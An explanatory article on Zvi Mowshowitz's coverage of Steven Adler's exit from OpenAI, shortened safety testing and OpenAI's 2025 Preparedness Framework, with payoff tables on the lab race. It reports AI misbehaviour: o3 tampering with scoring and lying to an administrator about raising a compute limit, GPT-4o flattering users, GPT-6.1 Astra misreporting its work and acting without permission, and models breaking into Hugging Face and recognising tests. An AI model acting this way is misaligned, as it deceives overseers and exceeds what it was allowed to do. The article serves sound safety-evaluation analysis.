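# Zvi Mowshowitz on Steven Adler and the 2025 OpenAI safety departures

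## Steven Adler's January 2025 warning and Mowshowitz's response

Zvi Mowshowitz writes Don't Worry About the Vase, a newsletter about artificial intelligence. Its main feature is a numbered weekly post on AI news, in which he quotes researchers, executives and critics at length and adds remarks that run from a single word to several pages. He also writes a numbered series on OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He thinks AI systems smarter than people could well kill everyone, and he judges AI companies largely by how they handle that danger. He works fast, and in *AI #101: The Shallow End* (2025) he wrote that his schedule usually leaves no time for a fact checker or a true editor, and that a few times a month he has to correct something worse than a typo. During 2025 he covered several stories about safety at OpenAI, including departures of safety staff, a press report of shortened testing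 and a rewrite of the company's safety policy. The earliest was a public warning by Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had just left the company.

OpenAI had already lost much of its safety staff by then. In May 2024 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike resigned within days of each other. They had led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, NBC DFW reported. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Fortune (2024), Sutskever said when he left that he was confident OpenAI would build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at the company, told Fortune that nearly half of the staff focused on the long-term risks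 of AGI had left. In October Miles Brundage, the senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned after more than six years. Obsolete's *End of an Era* recounted that he thought OpenAI was not ready for AGI. OpenAI said it fully supported his decision to do research outside the industry, and it dissolved his team and moved its members elsewhere.

Adler was on that team. He had joined OpenAI in December 2020, when it had about 180 people. He later described his time there to the podcaster Nathan Labenz in Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis* (May 2025). He began in product safety, working out what customers could use the models for and how to catch those who broke the rules. OpenAI had no content policy yet, and its filter for harmful text was so inaccurate that part of his early work was resetting its flagging thresholds. He then led the preparation of GPT-4 for its first outside users.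 After that he moved to the governance team, where he and a colleague, Rosie Campbell, ran the work on dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could, for instance, deceive people or do AI research itself. His last projects concerned AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), ways for people to prove online that they are real people without giving up their privacy, and AGI readiness.

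Adler left in mid-November 2024, about three weeks after OpenAI dissolved the readiness team, and announced his departure on X on Monday 27 January 2025. That day investors were alarmed by DeepSeek, a Chinese company that seemed to have matched the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, reported for Fortune that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the new competitor "invigorating" and said he would bring some releases forward. Adler did not mention DeepSeek in his posts, but he warned about racing on a day when the race had visibly sped up.

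### What Adler claimed

Adler's short thread opens with his own fears. He was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development, and when he thought about raising a family or saving for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would get that far. He called an AGI race a very risky gamble with a huge downside. He argued for this in a few sentences, and some of his claims are better supported than others.

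He began with the claim that no lab has a solution to alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Few specialists would have disputed this in January 2025. *AI #101* collects several of their opinions from the same weeks. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, had published six thoughts on AI safety, the first of which was that the problem will not solve itself. The researcher known as davidad said he knew of nobody with a plan that could plausibly give more than 90% confidence of avoiding extinction within the two or three years that some labs expected AGI to take. Nat McAleese, also of OpenAI, was excited about the alignment projects his group had planned for the year, though planned projects are not yet a solution.

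Adler next predicted that the faster the labs race, the less likely anyone is to find a solution in time. Whether he is right depends on how alignment research gets done. If it needs calendar time for failed experiments and slow checking, a faster race leaves less of it. But stronger models might do some of the research, so that a faster race would shorten both the deadline and the time the work takes. Many people in the field are counting on this. In *AI #101*, Mowshowitz doubted that AI could do the main part of the research, because a model good enough to solve alignment at the strategic level would itself have to be aligned before anyone could trust its solution. He expected AI to help with smaller pieces. For Adler to be wrong, alignment research would have to speed up at least as much as everything else, and none of the people Mowshowitz quoted showed that it would.

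Third, Adler wrote that even a lab that truly wants to develop AGI responsibly has rivals who can cut corners to catch up, "maybe disastrously", and that this pushes everyone to speed up. He had seen a small version of this at OpenAI. He told Labenz that when another developer allowed some use of its models without a guardrail, OpenAI considered that in deciding whether to allow the same use, since the extra harm looked small once a competitor already allowed it.

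Adler ended by saying he hoped labs would be candid about the "real safety regs needed to stop this". He said he was taking a break and asked readers which ideas in safety and policy were important and neglected. He was interested in methods for controlling AI systems, ways of detecting a system that schemes against its developers, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

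### The "really bad equilibrium"

Adler described the labs as stuck in "a really bad equilibrium". In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. It is a bad one if another outcome would be better for every player. Adler gave no numbers, so the table below uses invented payoffs to illustrate the idea. Two labs each choose whether to be careful or to rush. The first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff, the second is Lab B's, and higher is better.

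| | Lab B is careful | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B is careful, Lab A gets 3 points by being careful too and 4 by rushing. If Lab B rushes, Lab A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing. So Lab A gets one more point by rushing, whatever Lab B does. Lab B can reason in the same way, so both rush and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and assurance doesn't solve it, because a lab that was certain its rival would be careful would still gain by rushing.

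If the 4s are replaced with 2s, rushing alone is worth less than shared caution. One reason for this change is that the winner of a reckless race may lose control of what it has built. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a similar point in remarks that Nolan quoted, saying that the heads of the racing companies themselves say whoever wins has a significant probability of causing human extinction. The altered game is a trust dilemma. Both labs being careful is now an equilibrium, but both rushing still is too. If Lab A thinks that Lab B will be careful with probability p, caution is worth 3p on average and rushing is worth 2p + (1 − p), which comes to p + 1. Caution is therefore the better choice when p is above one half. In this game, candour could end the race without any law. If each lab said what it fears and let the other see its testing, and both came to think the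 other's caution more likely than not, neither would have a reason to rush.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this kind, because states that care most about survival should not want a race that raises the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the systems. Their argument is about governments, but a company whose investors reward a lead of a few months may well face the first set of payoffs.

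Even in the friendlier game, trust gets harder as the number of labs grows. If one reckless rival is enough to spoil the outcome, a careful lab needs every rival to be careful. With seven rivals, each independently 90% likely to be careful, the chance that all of them are is about 48%, just under the threshold in the example. A newcomer like DeepSeek lowers that chance further.

A binding rule changes the payoffs. In the original table, a penalty of more than one point for rushing makes caution the better choice whatever the other lab does, because the 4 for rushing alone drops below 3 and the 1 for rushing together drops below 0. If the regulator catches only half of those who rush, the penalty must be more than two points. The rule also has to cover every serious competitor, or a lab that obeys it gets 0 while a lab outside the law rushes and gets 4.

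Adler's posts don't make clear which game he thought the labs were in, but his comments to Labenz suggest the harder one, a prisoner's dilemma. He said that the labs were all "defecting", the usual word for the selfish move in that game, and that the first to speak up for safety measures would be worse off for it. He gave the hypothetical example of a lab that wanted tighter export controls on chips. It might keep quiet for fear of offending Nvidia, its supplier, and if it sounded out its rivals, one of them could tell Nvidia. On this view, speaking up is itself risky, and each lab would rather another went first. In its charter, OpenAI did offer a kind of assurance by promising to stop competing with and start assisting a project with compatible values that came close to AGI. Adler had found this inspiring when he applied to work there. By 2025 he accepted that OpenAI could hardly act on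 it without a willing partner, and in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, he was proposing a minimum testing period for the most advanced models.

### What Mowshowitz wrote

Mowshowitz gave the exit only a few lines in *AI #101*, under the heading "The Mask Comes Off (2)". He described Adler as "another AI safety researcher quitting OpenAI" who says the odds are against us and does not see enough hope to try from inside. He picked out four of Adler's phrases and said they apply even more now than when Adler used them. He did not explain what had changed, though the issue opens with a lot of DeepSeek news. He then reproduced the posts in full and closed with "Yikes? Yikes." He did not analyze the equilibrium or say which regulations Adler might have had in mind.

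Mowshowitz touched on the logic of the race elsewhere in the issue. At Davos, Yann LeCun of Meta had asked why Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, keeps working on AI if he believes its risks are about as large as its benefits. Mowshowitz thought this was a very good question. He presumed the answer was that people like LeCun would build it anyway and leave Amodei no choice, which is how Adler's equilibrium would look to a single lab. He added that maybe we should try to fix this.

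In the section just before the one on Adler, Mowshowitz responded to Jerry Tworek, an OpenAI researcher who had posted a friendly message about Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and later sued it. Tworek wanted Musk to appreciate OpenAI's work. He wrote that no other organisation had done so much to spread awareness of AI and access to it, and that "a ton of people" at the company cared deeply about the rollout going well for the world, as he thought it had so far. Mowshowitz replied that nobody doubts they care, but he worried that OpenAI is "on a trajectory to get us all killed" and misunderstands why. He also accused it of systematically forcing out many of its best safety researchers, breaking safety promises, lobbying dishonestly against reasonable regulation, and attempting "the largest theft in history" at the expense of its own non-profit. He said the list was incomplete and that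 he was glad to help those inside OpenAI who were trying to make things turn out well.

Mowshowitz made these charges there without arguing for them, and they need different kinds of support. The first is a forecast based on his general view of where AI is heading. Anyone can check the charges about promises and lobbying against the records. Judging whether OpenAI forced researchers out depends a good deal on the researchers' own accounts.

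Adler's argument offers a different answer to Tworek, without assuming bad faith. Both labs in the table can prefer caution and still rush, so we can infer little about the outcome from their staff's good intentions. Adler's posts make no specific accusation against OpenAI. He writes about "a lab", "others" and a pressure on all of them. Mowshowitz filed the posts under "The Mask Comes Off", making Adler's complaint about the industry part of his case against OpenAI.

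OpenAI's attitude to regulation offers some evidence about which of the two readings is right. A lab trapped in a prisoner's dilemma ought to welcome a rule that binds its rivals too, since that would raise its payoff from 1 to 3. Yet OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models put a safety plan on record, and could have held them liable if their unreasonable behaviour led to a catastrophe. Adler, who referred listeners to Mowshowitz's summary for the details of the bill, told Labenz that much of the OpenAI executives' reasoning did not hold up, and that he did not believe they would have backed a federal version. OpenAI's opposition supports the harsher reading, though a lab might also oppose a state law because it doubts that the law would restrain competitors abroad. Adler took a milder view, and supposed that at least some people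 at OpenAI saw safer courses of action but felt unable to take them.

Mowshowitz inferred that Adler left because he saw too little hope in working from inside OpenAI. Adler gave no reason for leaving in his posts, and he said he would miss many parts of the job. In his interview with Labenz, he made several criticisms that would fit Mowshowitz's inference: people at OpenAI took it on faith that AI would not advance too fast to control, tighter secrecy put even the safety staff at a disadvantage, and it had become harder to speak candidly with colleagues. But he did not tie these criticisms to his decision to leave. Mowshowitz left out a plainer explanation, which is that OpenAI had just dissolved the team Adler worked on. Both explanations could easily be true, since a researcher who loses his team may conclude that he can do more elsewhere.

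## The Financial Times report on shorter safety testing

On 11 April 2025, about ten weeks after Adler's posts, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. Cristina Criddle, who wrote the article, relied mainly on eight unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's testing. They told her that the tests had become less thorough and that staff and outside groups lacked the time and resources to find and reduce risks. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) summarised the story for Semafor the same morning, and Goldbach reproduced most of Criddle's article on his blog in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*.

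Testers had six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and one of them said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. The next big release was o3, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI hoped to launch it within a week or so, and gave some testers less than a week to examine it. One of them said OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important, and called the hurry "a recipe for disaster".

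Criddle's sources also complained about which version OpenAI tested. The company ran safety tests on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, and then kept improving the model before release. A former member of its technical staff called this bad practice. Adler, whom Criddle quoted by name, commented on OpenAI's separate promise to test versions fine-tuned for misuse. He said the public deserved to know if the company was not keeping that promise.

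OpenAI replied that it had shortened the timeframes by making its testing more efficient, partly through automation. It described the checkpoints as "basically identical" to the models it launched, and said it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had struck "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI released o3 five days after the article appeared.

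Anonymous sources can have grievances, and readers cannot check what these eight people saw. But OpenAI agreed that testing had become shorter, so the dispute is over whether it had also become worse.

### What testers do with the time

Automation can make up for lost weeks only if it speeds up the slow part of the work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped found, says in its guide *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that a valid test needs proper elicitation (drawing out the model's abilities), consistent procedures, suitable comparisons and careful statistics. In practice, testers first connect the model to a set of tasks and the tools it needs, such as a command line. They then try to elicit its abilities. A model can fail because it lacks an ability, or because the instructions were clumsy or a tool was missing, so testers read the failures, change the setup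 and try again. Once the setup works, they run each task many times and compare the results with those of people or older models. They also have to check that the successes are real. If they find something dangerous, the company needs time to fix it, and someone should then test the fix.

The tests of o3 show why the checking matters. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, asked the model to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for instance by altering the timer to record a tiny running time. METR counted such runs as failures, but a fully automated test without that check would have recorded an implausibly good result.

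METR saw this kind of cheating in about 1% of all attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of showing a behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. For a behaviour ten times rarer, testers need about 3,000 attempts to reach 95%. Automation helps a great deal, because a computer can run thousands of attempts overnight. But the cheating was about twenty times as common in the chip exercise as overall, so a tester without that exercise could have run many more attempts and seen much less of it.

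Some abilities surface late partly because someone has to think of the right task, and partly because abilities combine. In *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, Mowshowitz judged that o3 was only modestly more intelligent than earlier models, and that its real strength was using tools and stringing those uses together. Testers have far more combinations to explore in a model like that than in one that only answers questions. When OpenAI updated its safety policy in April 2025, it argued that testing had to keep up with its more frequent model improvements, and said it was building a growing set of automated tests. It also promised "deep dives" by experts, which still take people's time, to make sure that the automated tests measured the right things.

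Even when testers have many days with a model, their access during that time can be limited. Some testers told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit.

### Mowshowitz's argument

Mowshowitz discussed the article within days, in the thirteenth post of his series on OpenAI. He wrote that OpenAI's early record on release decisions was "amazingly great" by any practical standard, and that the company used to spend many months preparing a release even though its models were less dangerous then. He thought the record had since become much worse, because OpenAI was rushing to be first and to look as if it was winning.

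He mainly argued that nobody can do this kind of testing properly in days, because people need time to think, adapt, probe the model and build tools for it before they can see what it can do. He said OpenAI had great people working on the problem but was asking them to do the impossible. He called testing a version that doesn't match the release "even more impossible".

Mowshowitz partly blamed the reaction to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose success had alarmed investors on the day Adler posted. He thought DeepSeek had done something impressive with its reasoning model, r1, but that it was always many months behind the leaders and that people had greatly exaggerated its cost advantage. He argued that this misreading led to panic and sudden pressure on OpenAI to release models sooner and show that it and America were still ahead. He compared the mood to the "missile gap", John F. Kennedy's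 mistaken claim that the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union in missiles.

In the same post, Mowshowitz went through an interview Altman had just given at the TED conference. Altman said that OpenAI slows down all the time when a model isn't reliable enough, and that its launch record was good. So the two agreed about the early record but disagreed about what had happened since.

### Whether DeepSeek caused the rush

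OpenAI had rushed safety testing at least once before the DeepSeek alarm of January 2025, so the alarm cannot explain every rush. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week before the model's launch that May.

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published figures on how long outside testers had with each model. An AI system did most of the research and the author spot-checked it. The list covers only the cases where someone disclosed a duration, so it may not be typical. These are its main entries for OpenAI since 2024.

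| Model | Release | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months before launch |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
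| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR had six days to test o1-preview, four months before the DeepSeek alarm, and at least 15 days to test o3, less than three months after it. If panic over DeepSeek had been the main cause of short testing, METR should have had less time with o3 than with o1-preview. The Financial Times's sources did blame competition, but the rivals Criddle names are Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. DeepSeek may well have added to the pressure on OpenAI, since Altman said on the day of the alarm that he would bring some releases forward. But the evidence suggests the company was already hurrying, and Mowshowitz claimed only that the reaction was part of the story.

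The GPT-4o entry also shows how easily figures like these can mislead. Red-teamers, who try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, had worked with unfinished versions of it since early March. The one week in the Washington Post's report was for OpenAI's own tests near the end, so both figures can be right. The six months for GPT-4 and the few days for o3 may likewise differ partly because the first covers early exploration and the second covers final checks, although the testers who spoke to Criddle clearly felt that something had been lost.

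Anthropic has also given testers little time. According to miclchen, METR had about a week with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop. Anthropic presents itself as the more cautious company, so its short testing periods support Adler's view that labs push one another to move faster, and make OpenAI's haste look less like a failing particular to OpenAI.

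### What more time would have caught

METR's work on o3 is a fair test of the claim that a model can't be properly tested in days. OpenAI summarised the results in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the safety report it published with the release. METR estimated that o3 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, longer than any other public model could manage. Apollo also found deception. In one exercise, Apollo gave the model 100 computing credits, too few for an urgent job, and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500, and when an administrator later asked about this, it replied that it had kept to the original limit. Neither group thought o3 likely to cause a catastrophe.

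So testers could find serious misbehaviour in two or three weeks, and "impossible" is too strong if it means that they learn nothing useful. METR was less satisfied, and wrote that it had done the work "over only three weeks". It also raised a problem that more time would not solve. Tests of a fully trained model give only limited assurance, because a model that hides its abilities may show no sign of this in its answers. To detect this, testers probably need to see the model's internal reasoning, and they may need to start while it is still in training.

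OpenAI handled the checkpoints somewhat better than Mowshowitz feared. It gave outside assessors the final launch candidates as well as earlier versions, though METR's reported work was on the earlier ones. If the versions really were "basically identical", OpenAI could show it with little effort by running a sample of the same tests on both.

Access improved over the following year. For GPT-5, METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be trusted. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls this evaluation "a big step forward". By June 2026, as METR (2026) reported, OpenAI was providing the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version of it and its raw reasoning. This largely addresses the complaint about mismatched versions. However, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve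 METR's post before publication.

Two weeks after the Financial Times article, OpenAI had a different kind of failure. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, then withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that its automated tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the new version, but that some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway. Its release checks included no specific test for flattery.

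This supports Mowshowitz's view that OpenAI's release decisions had got worse, and it is awkward for OpenAI, which had just defended automated testing. It is weaker support for his explanation, because another month of the same tests would have given the same reassuring results, and the testers who noticed a problem noticed it in time. OpenAI needed a test for flattery, or more willingness to act on its testers' doubts. Adler ran his own tests of ChatGPT's flattery in May, after the withdrawal, and described the results as "extremely weird".

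### A minimum testing period

Adler published his proposal for a "minimum testing period" for the most advanced AI on 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released o3. He gave his reason in the subtitle: "When rushing wins, we all lose. Safety shouldn't put you behind." If every lab had to wait, none would gain by rushing. Two weeks later he argued for minimum practices that apply to all labs, rather than relying on a "race to the top" in which labs compete to be the safest.

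It isn't obvious how much testing time a rule like this should require. One benchmark is the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which, in a passage that miclchen quotes, treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most serious risks and methods of testing. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5 exactly four weeks before release, so a company in a race can manage it. Going by the 15 days in o3's system card, a four-week rule would have added about two weeks to that model's testing. But four weeks of testing would have missed the dangerous capabilities that testers found two months into their work on GPT-4. Three months might have caught them, but requiring that much time would burden companies far more.

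The main drawback of a fixed wait is that each release comes later, though releases don't become less frequent, because a lab can train its next model while others test the last one. Users wait longer for improvements, including in safety, and the lab waits longer for revenue. If the rule doesn't cover some competitors, the labs that obey it also fall behind, as in the payoff table for Adler's race.

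The rule also has to define what counts as a new model. OpenAI updates its models often, sometimes without a major new training run. A four-week wait for every change would delay small repairs, but a rule that exempted updates would have exempted the flattering version of GPT-4o. The rule also has to define when the testing period starts. If it starts when a tester receives an early checkpoint, a lab can use up most of the period on a version it never releases. Even a long period guarantees little if the tester has hardly any access. Adler later worked on that problem with Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper on rigorous outside assessment of AI companies' safety and security practices.

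### OpenAI's release decisions in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own safety tests. Zeff (2026) reported for the Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that the company had planned to launch the model by October. It was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, by then the head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had got worse in two respects. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

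This is the best evidence against treating Mowshowitz's 2025 verdict as permanent. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o despite a warning from its testers, but after a warning about GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up a product that it expected to sell within weeks. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

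The models had also become much more dangerous. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Testing that was good enough for o3 would be far from adequate for Astra.

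Some outside testers were still short of time, even with the new caution. Two months before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, they told Axios that they were getting days with new models where they used to get weeks. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said this was because companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He added that models were cheating more and learning to recognise tests, which makes each day of testing less useful.

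Testing before release is also no longer a safe way to discover problems. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their safety. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argued that public release is no longer the important barrier, since a capable misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests. A minimum testing period before release would not prevent that. Adler had written in April 2025 that companies should monitor their own internal use of AI, which would address the problem more directly. OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

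On 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce would begin assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company. Altman had said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive than that.

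## The new Preparedness Framework and the change of safety leadership in April 2025

On 14 April 2025, three days after the Financial Times article, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela wrote on LinkedIn that he had become an intern. He had been OpenAI's Head of Preparedness, in charge of its work on catastrophic risks from its models, and had given up the job about three weeks earlier without a public announcement. He said he had been a manager since 2009, had not committed any code for 11 years, and wanted to build things again, on a team applying AI to healthcare. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported the move the next day.

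Candela changed roles but stayed at OpenAI. That July, OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025) introduced him as the company's Head of Recruiting and said he had spent the three months in between coding daily. A spokesperson told Obsolete that he had been closely involved in preparing a new version of OpenAI's safety policy and would "probably be involved in preparedness in some capacity". His predecessor, Aleksander Mądry, had also stayed when OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning in July 2024, again without announcing it.

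The spokesperson said OpenAI had recently put all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff with one-year terms. Its chair, Sandhini Agarwal, had been at the company for five years and had led the group for two months. She was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including judgements about which safeguards a model needs. Agarwal took over only part of Candela's preparedness work, and several teams now shared the rest.

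OpenAI later went back to having a single head. It advertised the post in December 2025 at a base salary of $550,000 (SiliconANGLE, 2025) and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to fill it (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*). In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team the month before. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

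OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework around noon on 15 April 2025, shortly after Obsolete asked it for comment. When Obsolete asked about the report of shorter testing, the spokesperson pointed to the framework, said OpenAI's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous", and suggested that talk of reduced testing was not "very fair". But the framework sets no minimum testing time, so it doesn't show whether testers had enough.

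### Categories and levels

The Preparedness Framework sets out how OpenAI measures severe risks and decides what safeguards a model needs. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a path from the capability to severe harm.
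- **Measurable:** tests can follow the capability closely.
- **Severe:** the harm reaches the level just described.
- **Net new:** people could not already do the same thing with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI found that three areas met all five, and made them its tracked categories. Each has two levels, High and Critical.

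| Tracked category | High | What OpenAI requires at High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known threats | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before outside release | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them from start to finish | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or carries out novel attacks given only a broad goal |
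| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Strong security | Automates AI research completely |

OpenAI promises to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level. High is therefore mainly a condition on release, while Critical also restricts training.

OpenAI put five more areas into research categories, where it studies the danger and tries to develop better tests. The five are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. It removed persuasion from the framework and said it would deal with that risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

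OpenAI said it rewrote the framework because it needed protections it could rely on. Its models had been too weak to pose severe risks in the tracked areas even without safeguards, but it expected that to change soon. It said it dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had played no part in its decisions. On persuasion, it argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole and that the risks don't fit the framework's definition of severe harm.

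### The pledge to test fine-tuned versions

In the 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", without safeguards. For biological weapons, that would mean training a copy of the model further on relevant material and testing it. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to test a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, using the strongest settings and the best available tools. It mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do if it plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

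These tests can give different results. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 hard laboratory problems but refuses to help with 30 of those 40. It would solve 10 on an ordinary test and 40 on a test without refusals. If fine-tuning would raise the total to 60, the other 20 would show up only in a test of the fine-tuned version.

OpenAI matches the test to the access it expects an attacker to have. Someone who can use a model only through OpenAI's products can't retrain it freely. The company says that letting customers fine-tune an existing model may call for a new assessment. This approach leaves out a thief who copies the weights, and the old test was a better guide to that risk.

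Adler had raised the pledge with the Financial Times days earlier. He then wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Fortune). "Quietly" is fair, because OpenAI's list of changes doesn't mention a dropped promise. It has an entry on drawing out a model's abilities, but presents it as added detail. Adler also said he was "overall happy" with the update, which was probably a lot of work and "wasn't strictly required".

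The change may have made little practical difference. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI had already ignored the fine-tuning part of its old promise.

### The clause on rivals

The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge that it is making one, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. The reasoning is that OpenAI's caution prevents less harm once a similar system is available elsewhere. Adler had seen the company reason this way about individual guardrails.

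Goldman and Kahn summarised the clause as a willingness to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released one. Their summary leaves out most of the conditions. They quoted Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who said the race to the bottom was speeding up. They also quoted Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, who said that competitive pressure really governs such companies' decisions.

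Mowshowitz was more sympathetic in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, his May review of the framework. He thought it reasonable to adjust when a precaution no longer reduces risk, and he especially liked the public admission. He wanted OpenAI to also name the other lab and explain exactly which promise it was setting aside. He also worried that two labs could each call the other reckless, and suggested that a trusted third party compare their safeguards.

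The third party matters because the two labs may score each other's safeguards differently. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 8 and a rival's score 5. OpenAI may drop to 6, but a rival with the same rule can't then go below 5, because OpenAI is still more careful. If both labs accept the same scores, they stop there. But both can keep lowering their safeguards if each scores the other two points too low.

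### Mowshowitz's objections

Mowshowitz first complained that the framework covers only named and measurable threats. A risk has to meet all five criteria, so OpenAI can leave out a very bad one that fails a single test. He thought this could work for models that only do things people can anticipate, but not for a system smarter than the people writing the list. For the same reason, he disliked that OpenAI had demoted autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive and spread on its own. He also regretted that OpenAI had dropped "unknown unknowns", a category in the 2023 version for dangers that nobody had yet identified. OpenAI now plans to revise the framework once such a danger becomes known, which he said defeats the purpose.

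His main example was persuasion. In the 2023 framework, a model reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. If millions of people asked such a model for advice every day, it could plausibly cause severe harm that no tool from 2021 could. But the harm would build up over months, and OpenAI could in principle withdraw the model, so the harm would be neither instantaneous nor irremediable. Mowshowitz could find no other technical reason in the criteria for leaving persuasion out.

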